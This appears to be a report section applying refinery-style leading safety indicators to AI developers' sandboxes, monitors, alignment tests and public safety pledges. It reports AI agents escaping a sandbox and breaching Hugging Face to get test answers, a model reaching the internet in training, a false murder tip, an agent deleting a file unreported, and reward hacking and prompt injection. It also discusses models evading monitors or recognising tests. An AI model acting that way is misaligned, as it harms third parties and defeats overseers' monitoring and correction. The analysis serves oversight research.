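AI developers have even less history to draw on, but they can run experiments that nobody could run in a working refinery. A developer could build a simulated network, weaken one safeguard at a time and see whether its indicators worsen before the AI agents inside the network escape.

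### Risk indicators and control indicators

A plant's leading indicators measure its barriers because the hazard changes slowly. A propane tank, for example, holds about as much propane this year as last year. AI models change faster, so safeguards that contained one model may not contain the next.

In 2025 Simeon Campos and colleagues proposed a framework for AI risk management that uses two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators measure how large a risk is, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards against it work. A developer first decides how much risk it will accept. It then sets thresholds in pairs, so that if a risk indicator reaches a certain level, a control indicator must reach a matching level to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

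The following example of such a pair is this report's own. If a model can complete half of a set of expert-level hacking tasks, the developer's monitors must catch at least 95 percent of the violations that testers plant, and testers must have gone 30 days without finding a way out of the sandbox. If the model can complete only a tenth of the tasks, an 80 percent catch rate would be enough.

A high score on a risk indicator means the developer needs stronger safeguards, not that safety has failed. A larger chlorine tank would likewise need better safeguards. A refiner would recognize the control indicators as leading indicators.

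The weak point in this method is matching safeguards to capabilities. Refiners can estimate how much a relief valve reduces the risk of a burst vessel, because valves and vessels have failed many times and engineers understand the physics. AI developers have no comparable record to show that a 95 percent catch rate is enough for a model that can do half of the hacking tasks. The thresholds above are guesses, and a developer's own thresholds would be partly guesses too. Writing them down before testing a model at least prevents the developer from deciding afterward that its existing safeguards happen to be sufficient.

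### OpenAI's layers of protection

To apply the British method, a developer needs a list of its barriers. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, the company explained how it had changed its safeguards since the Hugging Face incident. It organizes them in four layers so that it does not depend on any one of them. The post discusses these protections:

- **Alignment**, meaning training a model so that it behaves as its developer intends
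- **Sandboxing**, meaning isolating the model from the internet and other systems
- **Monitoring**, meaning checking the model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble
- **System-level controls**, meaning limits on what a model can do and reach once people use it for real work

The balance between safeguards changes as a model moves from training to internal use and then to release. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is not yet sure how the model will behave. It now trains its frontier models on virtual machines in an isolated network, without live internet access. Once employees use a model with their code and internal systems, a closed sandbox is no longer practical, so alignment and system-level controls matter more.

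Developers should therefore report the indicators separately for each stage. The British regulator similarly lets a company give more weight to whichever barrier is most critical at a particular plant.

### A set of leading indicators for a developer

The table below is this report's own illustration of the British method applied to the four protections. Monitoring has two measures because neither is much use without the other. The targets are placeholders that a developer would have to adjust with experience.

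| Protection | Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Overreach in tests | Test runs in which the model tries to act outside its authorized scope | All test runs that give it a chance to | Below 1 in 1,000, and no worse than the previous model |
| Sandboxing | Age of unfixed red-team findings | Total days since testers found each unfixed way out | Number of unfixed ways out | Average under 7 days, and none over 14 |
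| Monitoring | Coverage | Tool-using runs that a monitor checks | All tool-using runs | 100% |
| Monitoring | Catch rate | Planted violations that monitors flag | All planted violations | At least 95% |
| System-level controls | Waivers | Tool-using runs that go ahead without a required safeguard | All tool-using runs | Zero for the most capable models |

A developer can estimate the share of real violations it will detect by multiplying the share of runs it monitors by the share of planted violations its monitors catch. If monitors check 98 percent of runs and catch 80 percent of planted violations, they will detect about 78 percent of real ones, provided the real ones are as easy to spot. Raising coverage to 100 percent would add less than two percentage points, while raising the catch rate to 95 percent would add about 15.

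Planted violations take little effort to produce, so a developer can use enough of them to measure how often its monitors fail. By the rule of three, monitors that catch all of 60 planted violations could still be missing up to 5 percent, so the test needs about 60 to support the target even if the monitors catch every one. If they miss any, the test needs to be larger. The people who write the violations should not also build the monitors, for the same reason that a plant's maintenance chief should not set the tolerance for overdue maintenance.

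**Sandboxing.** Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that they should be isolated from. The number of weaknesses they find is hard to interpret, because a rise can mean that the sandbox is getting worse or that the attackers are getting better. The time that staff take to fix a weakness is clearer. It also determines how many gaps are open:

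gaps open at any moment = gaps found per day × average days to fix one

If testers find one gap every two days and staff take 14 days to fix each, an agent has seven known ways out at any moment. Halving the repair time would halve that number, just as the number of stuck valves in the relief valve formula depends on how long each one stays stuck. The average age of open findings can mislead on its own, because a batch of new findings lowers it even if the old ones remain unfixed. The target therefore includes a limit on the age of the oldest finding. A gap should count as fixed only after testers have tried it again and failed to get through.

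**System-level controls.** A waiver is permission to go ahead without a safeguard that company rules require. Texas City had the equivalent when managers started the unit knowing that its level gauge was faulty. A log of such decisions would have recorded the danger before anyone pumped liquid into the tower. The measure uses runs instead of waivers because one waiver might cover an afternoon's experiment and another a whole training run. A target of zero is realistic only if staff can do their work without waivers. Otherwise, they may stop asking for them.

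The measured overreach rate, an alignment indicator, depends heavily on the tests, which the last part of this section covers. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need at least 3,000 independent test runs without a violation.

Each of these protections also needs a lagging indicator. This could be the number of times an agent escaped, for sandboxing; the number of unauthorized actions in real use, for alignment; and the number of times an agent used access it should not have had, for system-level controls. For monitoring, it is the time from an event to its detection.

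### How quickly a developer finds an event

Detection times in 2026 varied widely. Anthropic found the false murder tip 72 days after Claude submitted it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

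One possible indicator is the average number of days from an event to its detection. Events that have not been discovered yet are missing from this average and from the event count, so the most recent period will look better than it was. A developer can reduce the distortion by reporting the share of events it found within a fixed time, such as one day, and revising that share as it finds more events.

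The Hugging Face breach gives some basis for choosing a target for how quickly a monitor should raise an alert. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. According to Business Today, this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. A monitor that took a day would still have been in time, though with little margin, but two days would have been too late. OpenAI had already adopted a 30-minute target in August, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes it as an alert within 30 minutes of "detecting" concerning activity. Read literally, that would count the 30 minutes only from when the monitor noticed something, whereas a useful target has to count from when the model acts.

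OpenAI knew exactly what the agents had done when it built the new monitoring system, so a good result in the replay shows little about how the system would handle the next incident. The September incident is a better test because nobody had planned it.

An alert is also useful only if someone can act on it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the order. The company would still need to know how long its staff take to give that order, which may well be the slowest step. It could measure this in unannounced drills.

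### What OpenAI already publishes

OpenAI has disclosed more about its monitoring than about the other protections, but it has mostly described its system rather than published figures that an outsider could track from quarter to quarter.

| Measure | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Overreach in tests | Test scores for its models, though not this exact measure |
| Age of unfixed findings | That it red-teams its sandboxes continuously |
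| Coverage | That it monitors all internal deployments with tools |
| Catch rate | How it samples activity that its first screen clears |
| Waivers | No figure |
| Detection time | Times for single incidents and one replay |

OpenAI's coverage claim amounts to 100 percent for internal use with tools, but only "most" settings for internal and external deployment together. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in either case, so an outsider can't calculate a rate.

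OpenAI collects data that it could turn into an indicator of the catch rate. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a system in which simple classifiers first screen a model's internal activity. OpenAI then sends a random 5 percent of the activity they clear for further review. If reviewers found five violations in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the classifiers had missed about 100. If the classifiers cleared a million pieces of activity and reviewers found no violations in a sample of 50,000, the classifiers could still have missed up to 60, by the rule of three.

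The sample leaves out some of the riskiest activity, because frontier training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the first screen and go directly to an AI reviewer. It also relies on the later reviewers to recognize what the classifiers missed, so if a model hides its actions well enough to deceive both, nobody will count those violations. Planted violations don't have this second problem, because the people who planted them know they are there.

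Outside evaluators may eventually provide some of the missing figures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run.

OpenAI has published test scores the longest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the Safety Evaluations Hub it opened in May 2025 shows how its models perform when tested on harmful requests, attempts to get around their safety training, factual accuracy and conflicting instructions. These scores are useful to customers, but none measures whether OpenAI's sandboxes or monitors work.

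### Test scores as indicators

A test score measures how often a model misbehaves in situations that testers set up. It resembles an inspection result at a plant, which API would put in Tier 3 if it fell outside the acceptable range. Testers can measure many models the same way, so test scores avoid the lack of standardization that the CSB criticized in Tiers 3 and 4.

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It publishes results on 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia. Some measure risk, such as whether a model has knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons, and others measure how well safeguards hold. The two kinds should not be averaged, for the same reason that key risk indicators are kept separate from key control indicators. A model with a high score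 for dangerous knowledge is in a very different position if its resistance to misuse is high than if it is low.

The two benchmarks that bear most directly on AI safety events measure reward hacking and prompt injection. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows an attacker's orders. The figures below come from iAfrica, which drew on a TechCrunch report, and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which adds the figure for Kimi.

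| Test | Model | Developer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
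| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Google's results at opposite ends of the two tests come from different models, so they do not show that resisting one problem makes a model worse at resisting the other. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for the best models on reward hacking and names GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who uses such a score as an indicator needs to record the exact model version and the date.

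In the reward-hacking test that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and testers run each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. In real use, that would be an unauthorized action, so the test measures something close to the events a developer would want to prevent.

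The small differences in the table may be due to chance, though the large ones are real. If each scenario has only one variant, a model gets 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8 percent means one hack. One hack in 125 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent, and five hacks with a true rate of roughly 1 to 9 percent, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be no better than the two Claude models. Repeated runs of the same scenario are less informative than runs of new ones, so the uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges show.

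The prompt-injection rates depend on how many times an attacker can try. If every group of 15 attempts had the same 2.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 150 attempts would have about a 21 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from failure. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and Dziemian (2026) reports that none of the models was immune.

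FAR.AI, a research organization, tested four models to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each one to help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no method that worked universally for less than an estimated $14,000. This measure is useful because a developer can compare the cost with an attacker's possible budget and set a minimum in advance. But the cost falls whenever someone publishes a cheaper method, so a developer would have to repeat the test often.

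Results also depend on how testers define failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated. This finding and the 0.8 percent figure could both be true of the same model. The British finding means only that each model cheated at least once, and almost any model will do so if testers run enough tasks.

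Reward hacking may give warning of worse behavior. The Hugging Face breach was itself a case of it, since the agents broke in to get the answers to a test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The study comes closer to evidence of a shared cause than anything available for overdue inspections, although it rests on one developer's experiments.

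OpenAI and Anthropic have the models with the lowest reward-hacking rates, but they also disclosed the most prominent incidents of 2026. One possible explanation is that both companies look harder for incidents and disclose more of them. Another is that the tested models are newer than the ones involved in the summer's breaches. A more capable model may also do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it rarely does. Comparing developers on test scores alone would miss these incidents and the possible reasons for them.

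A test score is also reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes OpenAI's training guidelines, which recommend that developers track how often models recognize that they are being tested and set limits beyond which training or release cannot continue. It would be useful to report that share with any test score. If the overreach rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent while the share of runs in which the model recognized the test rose from 5 to 40 percent, nobody could tell whether the model had improved.

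A test score describes one of four protections. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model is reasonably aligned by default. Such a company may have no monitors or sandbox, so the score matters a great deal to it. A developer that runs a poorly scoring model in a sealed sandbox under good monitoring may be safer than one that gives a well-scoring model free access to its network.

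## Writing a safety pledge that an indicator can settle

An indicator does not commit a company to anything. BP missed its own target for finishing process safety fixes on time at Texas City, and the public learned this only from investigators after the explosion. For outsiders to judge whether a company has kept its pledge, the company has to decide in advance on more than what to measure.

### Rewriting one pledge in seven steps

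Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, includes a goal to move toward an "eyes on everything" state inside the company by January 1, 2027. Anthropic (2026) wants its internal AI development to be "intensively monitored and comprehensively understood", with central records of all critical activities and AI systems that search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or models. The goal has a deadline and a clear purpose, but any progress would count as moving toward that state, so nobody outside Anthropic could show that the company had missed it.

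The table below restates the goal as a pledge, using the coverage and catch-rate measures described earlier for monitoring, so that an outsider could determine whether it was kept. The wording and numbers are this report's own illustration, and Anthropic has not agreed to any of them.

| Part | Wording it adds | What the company could claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | We will report the share of tool-using runs that our monitors check and the share of planted violations that they catch. | That its monitoring is intensive, whatever it covers |
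| Definition | A run is any session in training, testing or internal work in which a model can use tools. It counts as checked if a monitor reviews the full record within 24 hours. A separate team plants 200 violations each quarter. | That the runs it missed were not really runs |
| Baseline | From July to September 2026, the shares were 80 and 70 percent. | That an ordinary result is a great improvement |
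| Target | The shares will be at least 99 and 95 percent. | That any increase is a success |
| Date | We will meet both targets in every quarter from January 2027. | That it is still on the way |
| Publisher | Anthropic will publish both shares and the counts behind them within 30 days of each quarter's end, whatever they show. | Nothing, because it could leave out a bad quarter |
| What follows a miss | We will publish the cause, and will not start training a more capable model until we have met both targets again. | That it takes the miss very seriously |

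Suppose Anthropic then reported that its monitors had checked 1,970,000 of 2 million runs (98.5 percent) in the first quarter and caught 191 of the 200 planted violations (95.5 percent). It would have met the second target but missed the first, so it would have broken the pledge. Anyone with the four counts could work that out without deciding what "comprehensively" means.

The pledge has to be about the measured share of violations caught in a stated sample, because nobody can observe the true catch rate. The measured share varies by chance, so monitors that truly catch 95 percent of violations would miss the target in about two quarters out of five, while monitors that catch 97 percent would miss it in about one quarter in 25. A developer should therefore aim higher than its public target or plant more violations. The coverage target is 99 percent instead of 100 so that one lost file cannot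 break the pledge.

Without the baseline, an outsider could still check whether the developer kept the pledge, but couldn't tell whether the target required any improvement. If the monitors were already catching 98 percent, they could get worse and still meet a target of 95 percent.

### Why the Roadmap's goals are not binding

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. In September 2023, it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed certain capability levels, and to pause development and deployment if it could not.

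That pledge stated what would follow a miss, but its measure could not settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, it explained that some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but no one could be sure they had passed it. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

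Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what every developer does, so a company that stopped alone might let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic offered the Roadmap as part of the replacement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which the company will openly grade itself.

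The remaining duties concern reporting. Anthropic must maintain a Roadmap, publish a redacted version and announce whether it has met its goals. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers any changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals. About once a year an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes". If Anthropic misses a goal, its policy requires it only to report the miss.

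Missing a Roadmap goal would probably not lead to a fine under California's SB 53. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation, and Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this second framework contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. "Eyes on everything" is about those models.

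In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund gave the new policy a mixed review. At first they disliked the loss of the pause commitment, which had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They warmed to the new policy on a closer reading, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because a footnote in the old policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

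They thought the Roadmap improved on the old plans for more capable models, which Anthropic had never properly defined. Outsiders can judge progress towards a near-term goal more easily than progress towards an undefined standard. Their main worry was that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that it could at least commit to minimum staffing or spending for the goals. The blogger thezvi was blunter in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

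Anthropic's old promise specified a serious consequence but depended on a measure that could not settle whether that consequence was due. Most of the new goals have dates that anyone can check, but no consequence beyond publicity for missing them. It is easier to hold a company to the new goals in small matters, but I would not call them a replacement for the old promise.

### What became of the goals

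The copy of Anthropic's (2026) Roadmap that was online in June 2026 listed seven goals, each with a date. By August, Anthropic had closed one, reworded another and corrected a date, and on October 19 it revised most of the list.

| Goal in June | Target date | What Anthropic had done by October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| A policy roadmap for governments | July 1, 2026 | Declared it met on July 8 and later added two new policy goals |
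| "Moonshot" security research | September 30, 2026 | Declared it "broadly achieved" |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded it on July 10 and retired it on October 19 |
| Red-teaming that outdoes the bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Declared it met early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Left it unchanged |
| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | Left it unchanged |
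| Security improvements across the company | July 1, 2027 | Added data centers and platform security |

Anthropic dates and explains every change in a public log and keeps the old versions, so an outsider can at least reconstruct what happened. The log also shows how much depends on the company's own judgment.

On May 5, Anthropic moved the due date for the first phase of its moonshot research from May 15 to September 30, because it wanted the same people to work on broader security improvements first. That may well have been the safer choice. The company has undertaken to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them, but nobody outside could tell whether it had changed its priorities or failed to deliver. In October it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security but had not focused on matching physical security. Whether that amounts to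 "broadly achieved" depends on how much the physical security mattered to the goal.

The July rewording concerned the Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company had planned to update the public version within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under the new wording, which Anthropic described as a clarification, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it changed the text on January 1 and deployed the model on July 1, the deadline would move from April 1 to September 29. The new rule is easier to check for a public model, since anyone can see the release date, but it can allow a much longer delay.

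In October it retired the rest of that goal. It had met several parts, such as reporting in its assessments how well each model follows the Constitution. But it had tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Planting bad examples in the samples would have helped to show whether the data were clean or the checks were missing problems. Alignment, one of the Roadmap's four areas, now has no goal with a target date.

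The red-teaming goal came closest to a checkable pledge, because it included a baseline. Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and the company aimed to build a method that would outperform all of them combined. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11 on the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

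The 24 results are not independent, because the same questions recur. Even if only the eight questions count as separate trials, an evenly matched system would win all eight about once in 256 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But Anthropic ran and graded the comparison itself, and has not yet published the detailed account it plans. The result also covers only one kind of misuse. A stronger attacker finds more ways through the filters, so the result improves safety only if Anthropic closes those gaps, and the log has no figure for that.

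### How other developers' frameworks score

Most developers are further from a checkable pledge than Anthropic is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria came from co-author Simeon Campos's proposal for pairing risk and control indicators.

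Companies could score from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard, on each criterion. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54 percent overall.

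The scores were lowest where an indicator would be most useful.

| What the framework would need | Result among the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| A numerical threshold for dangerous capabilities | Eight scored 10 percent or less |
| A numerical standard for protecting model weights | Only two scored above zero |
| A numerical standard for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10 percent |
| Acceptable risk as a probability and a severity | No company stated one |
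| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Four companies shared the top score of 50 percent |

No framework contained a statement such as "attackers will get past our filters in fewer than 1 percent of attempts". One of the better thresholds was OpenAI's for AI that improves AI, which is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This threshold has a baseline and a number, though people could still disagree about what a generation is.

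Frameworks can also become vaguer. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI research accelerating substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and gave no number. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of these changes. A published change log, like Anthropic's, makes such changes easier to judge.

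The grades measure documents, so a company's score depends on how much it publishes and how well it writes, not on how careful it is. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Scoring also involves judgment, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI isn't meaningful. SaferAI, which conducted the study, helped G42 write the framework that came third. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which included a pause commitment that earned one of the 50 percent scores in the last row. Anthropic later dropped that commitment.

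### Whether there is anything to verify yet

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of the talk about verifying safety claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that the claims they do make are too imprecise to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it.

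She concludes that the field first needs far more evidence, both from the companies and from outside investigators who form and test hypotheses as scientists do. They should publish as much of that evidence as they can, so that competitors can copy what works, outside scientists can help set standards, and readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Indicators answer part of this objection. "Our monitors caught 191 of 200 planted violations" is a standardized claim, and if it were false, an investigator with the records could prove it. The same is true of claims about how long gaps in a sandbox have gone unfixed or how many times an agent reached an outside system, and none of these figures depends on what the model intended.

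Refiners have known for generations that escaping gasoline can explode, so a count of leaks is plainly relevant to the accidents they fear. AI developers do not know how a loss of control would happen, and a model that behaved well until it was capable enough to defeat its monitors would produce excellent results on safety indicators up to that point. No indicator in this report could therefore settle the claim "Our models are very unlikely to resist human control," even if the developer met every target.

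Cotra would gather evidence before setting standards, and Anthropic's trouble with its capability thresholds supports her view. API, by contrast, published common definitions in 2010 without showing that a company's Tier 2 rate predicts explosions, and the industry has 15 years of comparable figures as a result. Developers can likewise agree now on how to count unauthorized actions, since the counts would themselves be evidence, but nobody yet knows enough to set a number for acceptable risk.

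A count alone would still be weaker evidence than Cotra wants. Another developer would learn much more from a description of nine violations that monitors missed than from the number. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach included an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. A developer could publish similar detail about the violations its monitors missed, leaving out whatever would help an attacker.

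### Promising to do something or promising a result

The easiest pledge to check is a promise to do something by a certain date. One of Anthropic's early Roadmap goals was to write an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on March 29, 2026, and promised to set a follow-up goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. On May 5 it announced that it would not set one because other internal processes would be enough. It kept both promises on time, but an outsider can't tell from them whether anyone is safer.

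Anthropic's two newest goals are of this kind. By December 15 it will publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By January 15, 2027, it will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. It would miss the second goal only if it published neither by that date.

Large numbers can have the same weakness. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Both are real efforts, but 18,000 fixes could leave 100 issues open or 50,000, and the dangerous ones could be among the fixed or the unfixed. The average age of the unfixed issues would be more informative. Mathur also reports that the company delayed training its next model from November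 to January. This is different because the company gives up that time whether or not the safety work succeeds.

Promises of this kind are useful because the company controls whether it keeps them, so it can't blame a miss on bad luck. They may also be the only option for problems that nobody can yet measure. Where a result can be measured, though, the British regulator's preference for test results over inspection schedules also applies.

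A promise about results, such as "no Tier 1 event in 2027", is much closer to what the public cares about. But whether a developer appears to keep it depends partly on luck and on what share of events it detects. The chance that it reports no events that year is e^(−rate × share detected), again assuming events are independent.

| True rate of Tier 1 events | Developer detects all | Detects half | Detects a tenth |
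|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | 14% | 37% | 82% |
| 0.2 a year | 82% | 90% | 98% |

A developer that averages two serious events a year and detects a tenth of them has an 82 percent chance of reporting a year with none. A developer that is ten times safer and detects every event has the same chance. The safer developer would break a pledge of zero serious events nearly one year in five, and the other could improve its odds of reporting none by monitoring less.

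A developer could link the two promises by pledging to have no Tier 1 events and agreeing that a clean year counts only if its monitors also met their coverage and catch-rate targets. Luck could still produce a clean year, but poor detection would no longer pass for safety. Outsiders who discover events, as Hugging Face did, provide a further check.

Chance has much less effect on targets for how well safeguards perform in tests, because a developer that has two serious events in a year can plant 800 violations. However, staged violations may be easier to spot than real ones. For a public pledge, a test-performance target seems the best compromise at present. The developer would also publish the number of real events, but make no promise about that number until it has several years of figures.

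Developers could immediately promise to notify, within a fixed time, anyone affected by a real event involving their models. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after finding it, so it would have broken a pledge to do so within three days of discovery. But only Anthropic knows for certain when it discovered the tip. Counting from the event itself, Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. The police and the Australian government could check those figures against their own records. A limit of 30 days from the event would also give developers a reason to find events sooner, although it would do nothing about the ones they never find.

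## How safety metrics are gamed and what limits it

Once a developer has promised to reach a number, its staff have a reason to improve that number in the easiest way available. According to the usual version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A refinery with few leaks usually has sound pipes, so the leak count is evidence of the pipes' condition. If managers' pay depends on the count, they can lower it by repairing pipes or by recording fewer of the leaks, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which they did.

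CCPS says that a good indicator should be "independent of pressure to achieve a specific outcome". Few indicators meet that standard when money or reputation is at stake. Metric gaming means improving a reported number without improving the safety it is meant to measure. The table lists six ways to do this, with this report's own examples.

| Way of gaming | At a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
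| Not reporting | A worker bandages his own burn and tells nobody | An engineer reruns a test without logging the agent's escape |
| Reclassifying | A manager records a serious cut as first aid | A reviewer labels an unauthorized action a software bug |
| Staying under a threshold | Accountants price a fire at just under $100,000 | Staff record one long incident as several small ones |
| Flattering denominator | The company adds construction hours | The developer adds customer runs to its test runs |
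| Meeting the target on paper | A supervisor signs off an incorrect procedure on time | Testers plant violations that any monitor would catch |
| Neglecting what nobody measures | Managers put off repairing a gauge | Staff watch the newest model and ignore the older ones |

Several of these involve no lying, and people may do them without thinking of it as cheating.

### Workers who do not report

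Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that BP hired to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people and injured 17.

Transocean required everyone on its rigs to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen, and tracked the cards as a leading indicator. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), some of the Deepwater Horizon's crew were reluctant to write honest cards. One worker told investigators that he had seen people get fired over a card. Crew members also said that the quota produced unnecessary cards, which obscured real concerns, and that safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content.

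Under a rule of one hazard card per person per day, a rig with 100 people aboard would produce 36,500 cards a year, whatever the state of the well. The cards also favored hazards that anyone can see, such as a colleague without safety glasses, over hazards not visible from the deck, such as a weak barrier deep in a well.

Investigators can estimate under-reporting by comparing a company's log with a record the company does not control. Suppose a refinery's log lists 40 injuries in a year, a nearby clinic's files list 50 from the same site, and 20 appear in both. The log includes 20 of the clinic's 50 cases, or 40 percent. If it includes the same share of all injuries, the real total is about 100. The total would be higher if workers who hide injuries from their employer also avoid the clinic. An investigator could use the same method to compare an AI developer's incident log with the logs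 of websites its agents visited.

### Events close to a boundary

The recordable injury rate leaves out cases that need only first aid, so whether an injury counts can depend on the choice of treatment. Transocean also tracked serious injuries, which it defined as injuries that prevent someone from working the next shift. A supervisor who finds the injured worker a desk job for that shift keeps the case out of the count. The supervisor may be doing this out of kindness, so an outsider would struggle to tell gaming from good care.

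API's cost rule leaves similar room for gaming, because an accountant who wanted to avoid a Tier 1 event could describe a few repairs as upgrades, which do not count toward the cost.

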